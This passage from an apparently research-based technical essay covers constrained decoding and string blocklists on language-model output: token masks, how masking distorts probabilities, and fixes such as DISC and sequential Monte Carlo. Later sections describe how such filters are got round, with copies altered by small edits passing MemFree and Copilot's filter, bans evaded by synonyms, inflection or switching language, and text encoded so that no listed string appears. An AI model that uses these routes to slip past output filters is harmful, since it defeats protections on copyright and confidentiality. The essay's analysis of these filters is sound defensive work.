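An operator can also require canonical output. Cognetta and Okazaki show how to build a transducer that writes only canonical tokens, using a small three-state machine for each merge. The toy tokeniser has five merges, so it needs five of these machines in a row. A real tokeniser has tens of thousands of merges. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, applying them all to a pattern that matches nearly 90,000 strings took 229 seconds. Cognetta and Okazaki reduced this to 0.45 seconds by building one automaton for all canonical sequences in advance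 and combining it with the pattern. That automaton takes up 4.5 gigabytes, or 450 megabytes compressed.

This method gives a constraint that is both canonical and sound when applied to the set of all texts without "banana". It removes every text that contains the string before tokenising the rest, whereas the failed repair tokenises the forbidden string and then looks for those tokens.

### Why the construction covers every tokenisation

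The proof rests on how decoding works. Write d(t) for the spelling of a token t, and D(x) for the text that a token sequence x decodes to. *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* defines decoding as plain concatenation:

D(t₁ t₂ … tₙ) = d(t₁) d(t₂) … d(tₙ)

S(u) is the state of the letter automaton after it reads the text u. The automaton is deterministic and reads from left to right, so its state after reading u and then v depends only on S(u) and v.

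After any token sequence x, the combined machine is in the state S(D(x)). The proof is by induction on the length of x. The claim holds before the first token, when the text is empty and the machine is in its start state. Suppose it holds for x, and the model adds a token t. Reading the letters of d(t) moves the machine from S(D(x)) to S(D(x)d(t)). Decoding is concatenation, so D(x)d(t) = D(xt), and the claim holds for xt.

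The state depends only on the text the tokens spell, so all sixteen tokenisations of "banana" lead to the same forbidden state. The mask removes any token that would enter or pass through this state. The constraint is sound because a model under this mask cannot produce text containing "banana".

The mask also blocks nothing that the rule as written permits, because it removes a token only if adding it would make the text contain a forbidden string. For every constraint that a regular expression can describe, the DeepMind team proves that the combined machine accepts a token sequence exactly when its decoded text matches the expression.

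An allowlist has one limit, which is that the vocabulary must be able to spell the listed strings. If a rule allows any hexadecimal number but the vocabulary has tokens only for the digits 0 to 9, the model cannot write numbers that contain the letters a to f. The constraint is still sound, but it blocks strings that the rule was meant to permit.

### What the proof assumes

The guarantee holds if the user sees exactly the text d(t₁) d(t₂) … d(tₙ). Software can break this condition in several ways.

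The first is through partial characters. UTF-8, the usual way to store text, represents each character with one to four bytes, and a token may hold only some of them, so the automaton has to read bytes rather than characters. But a model can emit a stray byte that is not part of any valid character, and Vieira and colleagues point out that many software packages hide the resulting errors. If the decoder silently drops the byte, a reply made of "ban", a stray byte and "ana" appears on the screen as "banana", though the automaton never read that string. A decoder that shows a replacement symbol avoids this. An operator can also combine the blocklist with a second automaton that accepts only valid UTF-8.

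Special tokens, which control the conversation (one ends a reply, for example), cause a similar problem because a decoder may leave them out of the text it shows. Suppose the program uses such a token's internal name as its spelling. If the model writes "ban", then the special token, then "ana", the automaton reads the name in the middle, returns to the start and finds no match, but the user sees "banana". The automaton must therefore use the spelling that the decoder shows. If the decoder shows nothing, the spelling is the empty string, and the automaton stays in the state "ban". A simpler solution is to mask every special token except the one that ends the reply.

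Some programs also clean up the text after decoding. If "ice cream" is on the blocklist and the model writes it with two spaces, the automaton finds no match, but a later step that reduces double spaces to single ones will create the forbidden string. If the clean-up follows a simple rule like this one, an engineer can express it as another transducer and place it between the tokens and the blocklist automaton. Otherwise, the operator can switch off the clean-up or filter the finished text.

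The last condition concerns strings that begin in the prompt and end in the output, which the automaton catches only if it has read the prompt first. Stored token sequences are particularly unreliable here, even if the program also checks the prompt's tokens. Suppose a user of an autocomplete tool types "b", which the tokeniser encodes as [b], and the model adds "anana", whose canonical tokens are [an, ana]. Each part is canonical, but together they form [b, an, ana], which a ban on [ban, ana] does not stop. A letter automaton that has read the "b" moves to "ban" after the token "an" and masks "ana".

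## What masking does to the model's probabilities

With the same list, a character-level mask and a text filter forbid the same texts, but they do not give the remaining texts the same probabilities. A mask checks only whether a token can still lead to a permitted text, not how likely the model is to finish that text. The model can therefore begin a text whose only permitted ending is one it would otherwise almost never write.

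### A list of two strings

Suppose an allowlist contains only "ax" and "by", and every letter is a token. The model's first token is "a" with probability 0.9 and "b" with probability 0.1. It writes "x" after "a" with probability 0.01 and "y" after "b" with probability 0.9. Without a constraint, it writes "ax" 0.9% of the time, "by" 9% of the time, and something off the list the other 90.1%.

Conditioning the model on the rule discards the forbidden texts and keeps the permitted ones in their original proportions. "By" is ten times as likely as "ax" without the rule and stays so after conditioning, but masking makes "ax" the more likely of the two.

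| String | No constraint | Conditioned on the list | With the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| ax | 0.9% | 9.1% | 90% |
| by | 9% | 90.9% | 10% |

At the first step, both letters begin a listed string, so the model still picks "a" 90% of the time. At the second step, "x" is the only token allowed, so the mask raises its probability from 0.01 to 1.

Conditioning divides the probability of both strings by 0.099, the total probability of the list. Masking divides at every step by the total probability of the allowed tokens, which *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) calls the "feasible mass". The overall divisor is 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 for "ax" and 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 for "by". Masking therefore favours strings that contain an unlikely token where the mask allows no other.

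The same thing happens when one part of the list is much smaller than another. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that writes five random binary digits under a rule that permits only 00000 and strings starting with 1. The 17 permitted strings are equally likely, so conditioning gives each a probability of 1/17. Masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2, because the first digit is 0 half the time and the mask then forces the remaining digits to be 0.

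Ye and colleagues describe a shop that sells "used soccer shoes" and "soccer gloves" but no new soccer shoes. When a customer asks for something related to soccer shoes, the model gives the used shoes a probability of 0.324 and the gloves 0.06. Masking raises the gloves to 0.6 and the used shoes to only 0.36, because the model usually starts with "soccer" and can then write only "gloves".

### The factor a mask leaves out

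*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives a formula for exact conditioning. Let h(u) be the probability that the model, writing freely after the text u, will produce a permitted text. The correct probability of the next token t is then

p(t | u, rule) = p(t | u) × h(ut) / h(u)

In the two-string example, h is 0.01 after "a", 0.9 after "b" and 0.099 at the start. The correct probability of "a" is therefore 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.099, or 9.1%. A mask in effect replaces h(ut) with 1 whenever it is above zero, then rescales the resulting probabilities to sum to 1.

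A mask is therefore exact when all the allowed tokens at a step have the same h. If "x" after "a" and "y" after "b" both had a probability of 0.01, the model's output would almost never satisfy the rule without a mask, but masking and conditioning would both give "a" 90% and "b" 10%.

Ye and colleagues prove that the distortion can grow without limit as the model puts more probability on strings outside the list. They show only that for any such probability there is some model and some list with a large distortion, which is weaker than their conclusion that the bias is universal.

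### Regenerating until the output passes

If a filter discards each forbidden reply and generates a new one, it samples exactly from the model's distribution conditioned on the reply being permitted. Let r be the probability that a reply is forbidden, and p(s) the probability of a permitted reply s. The filter returns s on attempt k with probability rᵏ⁻¹p(s), because the first k − 1 replies must be forbidden. Summing over all k gives p(s)/(1 − r). This is the conditional probability of s, since 1 − r is the total probability of the permitted replies. For "ax", it is 0.009/0.099.

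A limit on the number of attempts leaves these proportions unchanged. The drawback is the computation required, about ten attempts on average in this example. Rewinding one token at a time takes less computation but distorts the probabilities in the same way as the mask.

### Why a program cannot simply calculate the factor

If a program could calculate h quickly, it could correct the mask at every step. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove that calculating h is #P-hard in general, even for a rule as simple as "the text must have exactly L tokens".

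Their proof constructs a model that encodes a logic problem. The model writes a random 0 or 1 for each variable in a formula, where 1 means true. If these values make the formula true, the model ends the text immediately; otherwise, it writes one more symbol first. Each step is easy to compute, because checking one set of values is quick. For the formula "v or w", three of the four pairs of values make it true, so the text ends right after the two digits with probability 3/4. A program that could calculate this probability for any formula could also count how many sets of values make the formula true, and nobody knows a fast way to do that.

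Pachet and Roy use the same model to show that finding the most probable complete text is NP-hard, even without a constraint. Each assignment of values that satisfies the formula gives one text with probability 2⁻ᵐ, where m is the number of variables. Each assignment that doesn't satisfy it gives two texts with half that probability each, because the extra symbol can take two forms. The formula therefore has a solution exactly when the most probable text has probability 2⁻ᵐ.

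These results concern the worst case, and many practical cases are easier. For a short allowlist, a program can compute the model's probability for every string and choose one with probability proportional to the model's, though Ye and colleagues consider this impractical for large lists. Rules that restrict only the beginning of a text are also easy to handle. Regeneration avoids the problem because it does not require h, and it is fast when most of the model's outputs already satisfy the rule.

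### Correcting the mask

Ye and colleagues' method, DISC, generates a string under the trie mask and multiplies together the feasible mass at each step. It accepts the string with probability equal to that product, and otherwise tries again. In the two-string example, the mask produces "ax" 90% of the time and "by" 10% of the time. DISC accepts 1% of the "ax" strings and 90% of the "by" strings, so accepted "ax" strings make up 0.9% of all attempts and accepted "by" strings make up 9%, the same proportions as in the model's own distribution.

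On average, this takes as many attempts as plain regeneration, so DISC stops after K rejections. It then generates K new strings and picks one with probability proportional to its product. With K = 4, it would write "ax" 47% of the time, roughly halfway between the mask's 90% and the correct 9%.

Even this partial correction improved results on lists of about five million Wikipedia titles. The first two tasks in the table used models trained to write such titles, and the other two used a small Llama model with only a prompt. Scores are out of 100, and each type of task has its own measure.

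| Task | No constraint | Trie mask | DISC, K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching phrases to articles | 76.4 | 76.8 | 80.0 |
| Finding relevant documents | 58.8 | 61.6 | 64.0 |
| Finding relevant entities | 34.0 | 60.0 | 73.5 |
| Finding evidence for fact checks | 16.0 | 27.1 | 29.5 |

Setting K = 2 gave most of the gain over the trie mask on every task. On the two tasks with only a prompt, K = 4 took about four times as long as K = 1. To save time, DISC also checks only the 50 most probable tokens at each step, so it can never generate a listed string whose next token ranks below the top 50.

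*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) speeds up regeneration and keeps it exact. After each failure, the algorithm stores the invalid beginning in a trie and subtracts its probability from the earlier choices that led to it. For example, if the model writes the invalid beginning "az", later attempts cannot start with "az", and "a" becomes slightly less likely at the first step.

A third approach, sequential Monte Carlo, writes several texts side by side, called particles. It repeats three steps:

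1. Add one token to every particle under the mask.
2. Give each particle a weight equal to the feasible mass at that step.
3. Draw a new set of particles from the old one in proportion to the weights, so that some particles disappear and others are copied.

With 100 particles, about 90 start with "a" and 10 with "b". At the second step, the "ax" particles have a weight of 0.01 each, or 0.9 in total, and the "by" particles have 0.9 each, or 9 in total. About 9% of the new set is therefore "ax", which is the correct share. With only four particles, there is a 66% chance that all of them start with "a", in which case no later step can produce one that starts with "b".

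*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* aims to get good results from fewer particles by improving the first step. One version uses a mask that counts the tokens left before the length limit and blocks any token that would leave too few to finish. An ordinary mask lets a model keep opening brackets until it runs out of tokens. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote function calls with 16 particles, 95.4% of the JSON outputs were valid with the ordinary mask and 100% with the new one.

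Another version estimates h with a hidden Markov model, a simpler text model whose memory is limited to a fixed number of states. The researchers train it on two million texts generated by the language model. This limited memory lets a program combine the hidden Markov model with the rule's automaton and calculate h exactly for that simpler model. Pachet and Roy's result rules out such a calculation for language models in general. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the same Llama model wrote database queries.

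| Particles | Ordinary mask | Mask that counts tokens | With the hidden Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 56.2 |
| 4 | 65.4 | 66.8 | 67.9 |
| 8 | 67.2 | 69.0 | 69.1 |

With eight particles, the hidden Markov model adds almost nothing to the mask that counts tokens. It makes each token take 3 to 10 times as long as in unconstrained generation, compared with 1.1 times for either mask. It is more useful on function calls, where it reaches 70.5% with four particles, while the ordinary mask reaches 69.7% with 16.

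Özgü and colleagues' method, SHIM, takes less compute. It collects 1,000 unconstrained outputs, records which obey the rule, and trains a small model to predict whether an output will obey it from the next token and the constraint's current state. It then multiplies each allowed token's probability by the prediction. The mask still removes the forbidden tokens, so the guarantee still holds.

The team measured the remaining distortion by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The average over 14 grammars for logic expressions was 0.16 with the mask and 0.04 with the simpler version of SHIM, which was also slightly faster. However, the team compared only the valid texts that appeared among 1,000 unconstrained outputs, so the measure leaves out any probability that the mask moves to texts the model rarely writes, where the distortion is worst. The simpler version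 of SHIM also did better than the mask on three of the four database queries tested.

### Effects on the quality of answers

A mask can also make answers worse by forcing the model to use unusual tokens. Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev (2024), in *Guiding LLMs The Right Way*, had Mistral 7B answer school mathematics problems in JSON. The model got 41.5% right without a constraint and 30.8% with a mask that blocked tokens spanning two parts of the format, such as a closing bracket joined to a comma. It could still write the same JSON text, but had to use other tokens to do so, and its spacing and then its reasoning changed. When the mask allowed the joined tokens, accuracy rose to 41.8%, about the same as without a constraint.

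Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that masking does no harm if the prompt and the reasoning before the answer stay the same and the rule permits the correct answer. Their proof is that masking divides by the feasible mass, which is never above 1, so the probability of a permitted answer cannot fall. In the two-string example, the mask raises "ax" from 0.9% to 90% and "by" from 9% to 10%. If "by" is correct, masking is slightly better than no constraint but far worse than conditioning, which would raise "by" to 91%.

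The proof also requires the rule to permit the correct answer in the form the model would write it. For example, a trie that lists a label only without a leading space excludes the same label with one. This could explain why Gemma3 12B chose fewer correct labels with the trie in Xu and Bouyarmane's test. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) similarly argues that constraints on programs do harm when the rule, the user's aim and the model's likely output do not match.

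In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments with eleven models, masking preserved or improved accuracy when the prompt and format stayed the same. The largest gains came from rules that carried information about the answer. One task was to join the last letters of four names. Llama3-8B got 53.6% right without a mask. A mask that enforced only the JSON format made no difference, but one that also required exactly four letters raised the score to 71.0%. In one example, a model had correctly found the letters o, y, a and a but answered "oya", and the mask made it write "oyaa".

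Strict scoring accounts for some of the other gains. An answer wrapped in code-block markers counted as a failure, even if it was correct. Only 0.2% of Gemma2-9B's unconstrained JSON answers to mathematics problems counted as readable, so its accuracy rose from 0% to 86.7% with the mask. Forcing the model to begin its reasoning with "Let's think step by step" usually helped, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's result on competition mathematics by 6.6%.

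### Where the probability of a banned string goes

A blocklist mask also redistributes the removed probability among the other tokens available at that step. The model has usually written the beginning of the forbidden string by then, so many of the remaining tokens would produce a similar string.

Suppose the toy model starts 80% of its replies with "ban" and the rest with "na", and only those that start with "ban" can contain "banana". The probabilities after "ban" are the same as in the earlier example of a ban, with 0.90 for "ana" and 0.02 for "an". After "banan", it completes the word 95% of the time. A ban on "banana" then has these effects:

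| Reply | No ban | Regeneration | Character-level mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "banana" | 73.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Starts with "banan" but has another ending | 0.1% | 0.3% | 16% |
| Is "ban" or starts with "bans" | 6.4% | 24.2% | 64% |
| Starts with "na" | 20% | 75.5% | 20% |

Regeneration mostly produces replies that start differently. With the mask, 80% of replies still start with "ban", and a near-misspelling is about 50 times as common as with regeneration.

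The replacement can also be a synonym. Nguyen and colleagues asked models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", but used a mask that allowed only ten alternatives, such as "Good", "Enjoyable", "Bad" and "Disappointing". Qwen3.5-4B conveyed the right judgement for 85.8% of reviews, compared with 94.6% when it could use the original labels. Nguyen and colleagues call this promising for content filtering, since the model remains useful without the prohibited words. But an operator who bans words to hide the information they convey would still reveal most of it.

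## Rewording and inflection under a string ban

A ban that works on letters blocks every tokenisation of a listed string, but it still permits many texts that convey the same meaning without that string. The model can change a word's ending, choose a synonym, describe something without naming it, or copy a protected passage with one comma moved.

### Inflected forms

A substring ban on "banana" also covers "bananas", because the English plural only adds a letter. Czech often changes the ending instead. The Czech word for "depression" is "deprese" as a subject and "depresi" as an object. Neither form contains the other, so a ban on one does not block the other.

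Jon and colleagues measured how often banned words return in English-to-Czech translation. They gave news sentences to a model they had trained to avoid banned words, banned the words in its first translation that a human translator had not used, and had it translate the sentences again. Only 9% of the banned words came back in the same form, but 34% came back in some form.

One sentence, about the lyrics of the rapper Mac Miller, had eight banned words:

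| Banned word | In the new translation | Change |
|---|---|---|
| domorodec (native) | domorodce | Ending |
| Millerovy (Miller's) | Millerův | Ending |
| texty (lyrics) | text | Singular |
| depresi (depression) | deprese | Ending |
| diskusi (discussion) | diskuzi | Spelling |
| pravé (real) | skutečné | Synonym |
| zahrnovaly (included) | obsahoval | Synonym |
| upřímnou (frank) | otevřenou | Synonym |

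To stop the system from switching word endings, the team trained a second model with stems in the list instead of full words. The table compares the two models. BLEU measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one, from 0 to 100.

| Banned items | Came back in the same form | Came back in any form | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full words | 9% | 34% | 38.5 |
| Stems | 22% | 39% | 36.9 |

The gap between the two shares narrowed from 25 to 17 points, which Jon and colleagues count as a partial success. But it narrowed only because more words came back unchanged. The share that came back in any form rose, so the model trained on stems did worse on all three measures.

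Since nothing enforced the list here, a letter-level mask would bring the 9% down to zero. It would not reduce the other 25 points and might add to them, because masking shifts probability towards close variants. Some of those 25 points may not be failures, though. If the human translator had used the same word with a different ending, the new ending was a correction. The count is also rough, because the program that reduced words to their dictionary forms matched only 96% of them even when it compared a translation with itself.

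Some words have no good substitute. In a sentence about the American Congress, the team banned the Czech word for "two-thirds" because the human translator had written "needed majority" instead. The model used the banned word anyway, and it is hard to see what else it could have written. Strict enforcement can ruin a translation in such cases. In the team's paraphrasing experiment, filtering out the main words of the first translation lowered BLEU from 46.5 to 8.7, even though the team scored the output against up to 1,000 human translations of each sentence.

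### Banning stems in a word game

A mask can enforce the kind of stem ban that the Czech model failed to learn. *Don't Say It!* tested this with the game of Taboo, in which a player describes a target word without using the forbidden words on a card. The rules also banned any word from the same family as a forbidden word. Two models, Gemma 3 4B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, described the targets of 194 Italian cards in up to 30 words each.

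The study compared two ways of enforcing the ban. The static version builds one mask before the model writes anything and uses it for the whole description. To build the mask, it reduces each forbidden word to its stem and its dictionary form, then removes every token that begins with one of these or is the beginning of one. The rewinding version removes nothing in advance and checks each word's stem only after the model finishes the word.

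The static mask removed 469 tokens per card on average, but 2,171 for "accipicchia", an exclamation of surprise. That card includes the phrase "per la miseria", so the mask removed "per" and "la", along with unrelated words that start with the same letters, such as "larghezza" (width). The 2,171 tokens are less than 1% of Gemma's vocabulary, but they include words that are hard to avoid in Italian. The rewinding version allows "larghezza" because it checks the word only once it is complete.

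The table shows the percentage of descriptions that followed the rules.

| Model | Not told of the ban | Instruction only | Static mask | Rewinding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.0 | 91.2 | 98.5 | 96.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b, with reasoning | 34.0 | 97.4 | 92.3 | 87.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b, without reasoning | 24.7 | 72.2 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

For Gemma, an instruction alone accounted for most of the rise from 34.0% to 98.5%, reaching 91.2% without a mask. With reasoning on, gpt-oss-20b followed the rules less often with the static mask or rewinding than with the instruction, mainly because it gave away the target itself, which was not on the list. It did so in 7.7% of descriptions with the static mask and 12.4% with rewinding, compared with 2.1% with the instruction. An operator who lists words related to a secret but forgets the secret itself would have the same problem.

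Among the descriptions that the study's human guessers read, about 6% of those written under a generation-time ban switched from Italian to another language, while those written with the instruction stayed in Italian. A list of Italian stems does not block the same words in English or French.

Instructions not to use a word become less reliable when the context makes that word more probable. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested Qwen2.5-7B on 2,500 questions with an obvious one-word answer, such as the capital of France, and told it not to use that word. Rana sampled 16 answers to each question. The model broke the ban in 5% of answers when the word's probability without the instruction was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was 0.8 or more. Naming the word in the instruction can even raise its probability, which happened in 27% of the questions where the model's most probable answer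 broke the ban.

Masking the banned word would have prevented all these violations. However, Rana's test is harsher than most real uses, because the model had to answer in exactly one word and the ban removed the best one, whereas a Taboo player has 30 words to work around a ban.

### What people could still guess

A Taboo player has to convey the target while following the game's rules. If an operator wants to hide information, a description that conveys that information leaks it even if the description follows the rules.

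Eight people tried to name the targets from the models' descriptions of 80 cards. They succeeded with 38.1% of the descriptions written under constrained generation and 23.4% of those written with the instruction. *Don't Say It!* suggests that blocking the obvious words leads a model to write precise paraphrases, while an instruction leads to cautious, vague descriptions.

The samples are too small to settle this. The percentages are 24 of 63 descriptions and 15 of 64, and two equally good methods would differ by at least that much about 7% of the time. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that gpt-oss-20b wrote the target itself more often under constrained generation, and any such description that reached the guessers was easy to solve.

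The test also does not show how much information the ban removed, because nobody tried to guess the target from unrestricted descriptions. A second test, which gives a rough idea, checked whether the beginning of the target was among Gemma's ten most probable next tokens after Gemma had read one of its own descriptions. This was true for 24.7% of the unrestricted descriptions, 17.5% of those written under the static mask and 11.3% of those written with the instruction. By this weak measure, descriptions written under the mask were guessable about 70% as often as unrestricted ones.

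People do much better than the models at the same task. The annotators also wrote 40 descriptions of their own, with time to think. Of these, 97.5% followed the rules, and 85% led other annotators to guess the target. Banning the words most closely tied to an idea therefore does little to stop a skilled writer from conveying it. The models scored lower largely because their descriptions were poor. Gemma, for example, described semolina as a small drop of salty liquid. Such mistakes are unreliable protection, since a better model would make fewer.

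### MemFree and the copying of training data

The third case is memorised text. Language models can reproduce passages from their training data, including private details and copyrighted prose. In 2022, Ippolito and colleagues built MemFree, a mask that blocks exact copies of such passages, to test whether that is enough.

MemFree blocks ten-token sequences from the model's training data. In the tests, its blocklist held every such sequence that occurred at least ten times in the Pile, the public collection of text on which the tested models were trained. At each step, the program adds the model's most probable next token to the last nine tokens. If the resulting sequence is on the list, the program masks that token and tries the next most probable one.

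MemFree stores these sequences in a Bloom filter, which has a row of bits, all 0 at first, and a few hash functions that map any string to positions in the row. To store a string, the program sets the bits at its positions to 1. To look up a string, it checks whether the bits at its positions are all 1.

Suppose a small filter has ten bits, numbered 0 to 9, and two hash functions. They give positions 2 and 7 for "banana", and 4 and 9 for "nab". After the program stores both words, bits 2, 4, 7 and 9 are 1.

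| String looked up | Its positions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| banana | 2 and 7 | Match |
| nana | 4 and 5 | No match, because bit 5 is 0 |
| bans | 2 and 9 | False alarm |

A Bloom filter cannot miss a stored string, because the program never sets a bit back to 0. It can give a false alarm, because other strings may have set all the bits that a new string needs. If the filter has m bits, k hash functions and N entries, the chance of a false alarm is about

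(1 − e^(−kN/m))^k

MemFree uses seven hash functions and allows a false alarm rate of 1%, which takes about 9.6 bits per entry, compared with 160 bits to store ten 16-bit token numbers. At 9.6 bits, the 1.6-gigabyte filter has room for about 1.3 billion sequences. A false alarm does little harm, since the model uses its next most likely token instead. But at 1% per check, about 40% of 50-token texts would contain at least one false alarm.

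The guarantee against misses covers only text stored in the filter. The 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model reproduced more than 12,000 training passages word for word without MemFree and four with it. Those four appeared fewer than ten times in the training data, so the filter did not contain them.

The list also blocks text that nobody would want to block. Ten tokens are enough to cover "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog" or the name of a statute. In a set of summaries of American bills, 89% of the reference summaries contained at least one blocked sequence. The problem is worse in other languages because GPT-Neo's tokeniser splits their words into many small pieces, so ten tokens cover less text. In one Russian test set, the filter matched 43% of all ten-token sequences.

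### The near-copies that remained

To measure how much copying remained under MemFree, Ippolito and colleagues gave four GPT-Neo models the first 50 tokens of passages from the Pile and compared the next 50 tokens they generated with the original. They used BLEU again, this time on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the filter, larger models produced text much closer to the original, but with it the score stayed near 0.6 at every model size. MemFree made the copies considerably less exact, though a score of 0.6 still indicates a good deal of overlap.

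A close copy can pass because the mask acts only when a token would complete a blocked run of ten. A model that changes every tenth token never triggers it, so a 50-token passage needs only five changes.

The changes were often trivial. After "California Department of Fish and", the filter rejected "Wildlife" and then "Game", so the model wrote "Wild" followed by "ife". Elsewhere it turned "French Quarter" into "French quarter" and "claim" into "claims". Other outputs had different punctuation or spacing, or "&" for "and". The prompts were ordinary passages with no instruction to disguise anything. The model took the most probable token that the mask allowed, which was often a slight variant of the blocked one.

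In 2022, GitHub's code assistant Copilot had an optional filter of this kind. It hid any suggestion that, together with the surrounding code, matched about 150 characters of public code, ignoring white space. Ippolito and colleagues gave Copilot the openings of widely duplicated texts, and it produced near-copies that passed the filter. In one, a standard software licence, it wrote "redistribut" for "redistribute" and put a few short words in capitals. Another differed only in white space, which the filter was supposed to ignore. The team suspected that the model had replaced tabs with spaces.

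These results describe models and filters from 2022, but later work shows that models also produce near-copies without a filter. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) gave models 50 tokens of a training passage and estimated how likely they were to reproduce the next 50 with at most five edits, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one token. Estimating this reliably by random sampling can take about 100,000 samples per passage. The researchers instead used a beam search to find the most probable continuations and added up the probabilities of the near-copies among them. The total is a lower bound on the true probability, and calculating it takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples.

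They called a passage extractable if this probability was at least one in a thousand. For OLMo 2 32B, 1.42% of 10,000 Wikipedia passages were extractable word for word, and 2.57% were extractable when near-copies also counted. For Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, 4,324 passages were extractable, and a test for exact copies would have missed 1,606 of them. For 1,289 of those, the model could not produce the exact text because the team's settings let it choose only among its 40 most probable tokens at each step. In one case, the model's version differed from the book only by a space after the dash in "money— that", and the model wrote that version 78% of the time.

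A ban on shorter strings would catch more of these copies. A rule that blocks only an exact match of all 50 tokens would miss all 1,289. A list of all the book's ten-token sequences would catch any copy with four edits or fewer, because four edits split the passage into at most five unchanged runs, and at least one of those must have ten or more tokens. Five edits can leave every run shorter than ten tokens. A short window finds most near-copies, but when it is used as a mask during generation, the model can get past it with a few more small changes.

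Models also copy text in everyday use. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) compared answers to ordinary requests with text on the internet. In the most extreme cases, nearly all of an answer matched existing pages, often in pieces from several sources. Asking the model to be creative reduced the average overlap but did not prevent occasional very long copies.

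### Later ways to prevent copying

Newer methods try to change more of the text than a single token. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, keep the Bloom filter but apply it to the finished reply. Their system, BloomScrub, works as follows:

1. Normalise the case, punctuation and white space, and look up every run of 25 characters in a filter built from the protected texts.
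2. Join overlapping matches into longer quotations.
3. If a quotation reaches the length limit, give the reply and its quotations to a second model and ask it to rewrite the text.
4. Check the new version, and repeat if necessary.
5. If a long quotation remains after the last attempt, refuse to answer.

The refusal ensures that no reply leaves the system with a quotation over the limit, and the rewriting keeps most replies useful. Zhang and colleagues tested BloomScrub on a Llama model they had trained on news articles so that it would copy them. This table shows the longest run of characters that any reply shared with the original continuation of its article.

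| Method | New York Times articles | CNN articles |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 542 | 314 |
| MemFree | 73 | 164 |
| BloomScrub, without refusals | 54 | 50 |

MemFree made the longest copied passages much shorter, but Zhang and colleagues found that the texts as a whole stayed close to the originals. They point to only two traces of the mask in their example sentence about a storm, a missing "ed" and an extra space. BloomScrub's second model rewrites the whole reply, so it can change sentence structure.

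The system can still over-block. With refusals switched on and a limit of 50 characters, it would refuse a reply that needed the name "The Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints", which is longer than the limit. With refusals off, the second model can leave such names in place, and 10.9% of replies based on the New York Times articles still contained a quotation of more than 50 characters.

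He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, do without a list. They run the main model next to a smaller one trained only on openly licensed text, which cannot have memorised a protected novel unless someone put it there by mistake. At each step, the program multiplies the two models' probabilities for every token, each raised to a power, and scales the results to add to one:

p(t) ∝ p_open(t)^(1−w) × p_main(t)^w

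The weight w is between 0 and 1. The program sets it as high as it can while keeping the result's KL divergence from the open model within a limit that the operator sets for the whole text. When the main model starts to recite a novel, it assigns very high probability to words that are unlikely under the open model, so the program lowers w.

Unlike a blocklist, a limit on divergence from the open model also acts on near-copies, since the open model gives them equally low probability. But it does not forbid any text, and its strength depends on the limit. Suppose the open model gives the tokens of a passage a typical probability of 1/20. An exact copy then uses ln 20, or about 3 units of divergence per token. A limit of 0.5 per token would make a long copy very unlikely, while a limit of 5 would allow all of it. He et al. tested limits from 0.1 to 20.

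Protection counted as high when a method closed at least 75% of the gap in copying between the main model and the open one. MemFree reached this level for one of six model pairs. In that pair, 37% of the claims in its biographies were correct, compared with 53% for Anchored Decoding, and its prose scored 3.2 out of 5 for fluency, compared with 4.0. The comparison puts MemFree at a disadvantage because its blocklist for each prompt held only one passage, chosen by a search program. If the search found the wrong passage, the mask had nothing useful to block.

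Another option is to train the model, as in *ParaPO* (2025), to reproduce less of its training text word for word. As with the trained bans in Czech, a model can still write a string it has learned to avoid.

### When the exact wording is the harm

Defenders of string bans can reply that much of this evidence concerns a task the bans were never meant to do. Some rules are about wording. American copyright law protects the way an author expresses facts, but not the facts themselves, so a newspaper can object when a model prints ten of its sentences in a row, but not when the model reports the same events in its own words. A string filter suits this rule because it ignores meaning. When Zhang and colleagues used BloomScrub to remove copied sentences from their model's output, the model's score on factual questions about the news articles barely changed, from 47.9% without protection to 47.8%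 with it.

A trademark is an even simpler case. If a shop's chatbot must never print a competitor's brand name, the list needs only that name and perhaps a few spellings of it. A customer may still work out which company the chatbot means, but the rule doesn't forbid that. For the fruit wholesaler, though, any sentence that reveals the ship's cargo is as damaging as the word "banana".

The reply is right about single names but only partly right about long quotations. A reader would still call a page of a novel a copy if one space were changed, and a court might too. Zhang and colleagues say that removing long exact quotations is necessary but not sufficient, because a close paraphrase can also infringe copyright. Even a rule about wording therefore has to cover more than one exact string.

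A filter can catch some altered copies. Normalising punctuation and white space makes "money— that" and "money—that" identical, and a short window finds the unchanged stretches between small edits. How the system responds to a match matters as much as finding it. A mask keeps the nine copied tokens and changes only the tenth, which is how "Wildlife" became "Wildife". A system that refuses or rewrites the passage can remove the copied tokens too.

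## Encoded text and checks on meaning

A near-copy with one comma moved still looks like the original, but an encoded copy may share no characters with it. A reader who knows the code can still recover the original exactly. A blocklist tests only the characters in the reply and does not check what a reader could decode from them.

### Why a finite list cannot cover every code

Suppose "banana" is on the blocklist of the toy model, which writes only a, b, n and s. A simple code replaces each letter with a pair of letters:

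| Letter | a | b | n | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | nn | ns | sn | ss |

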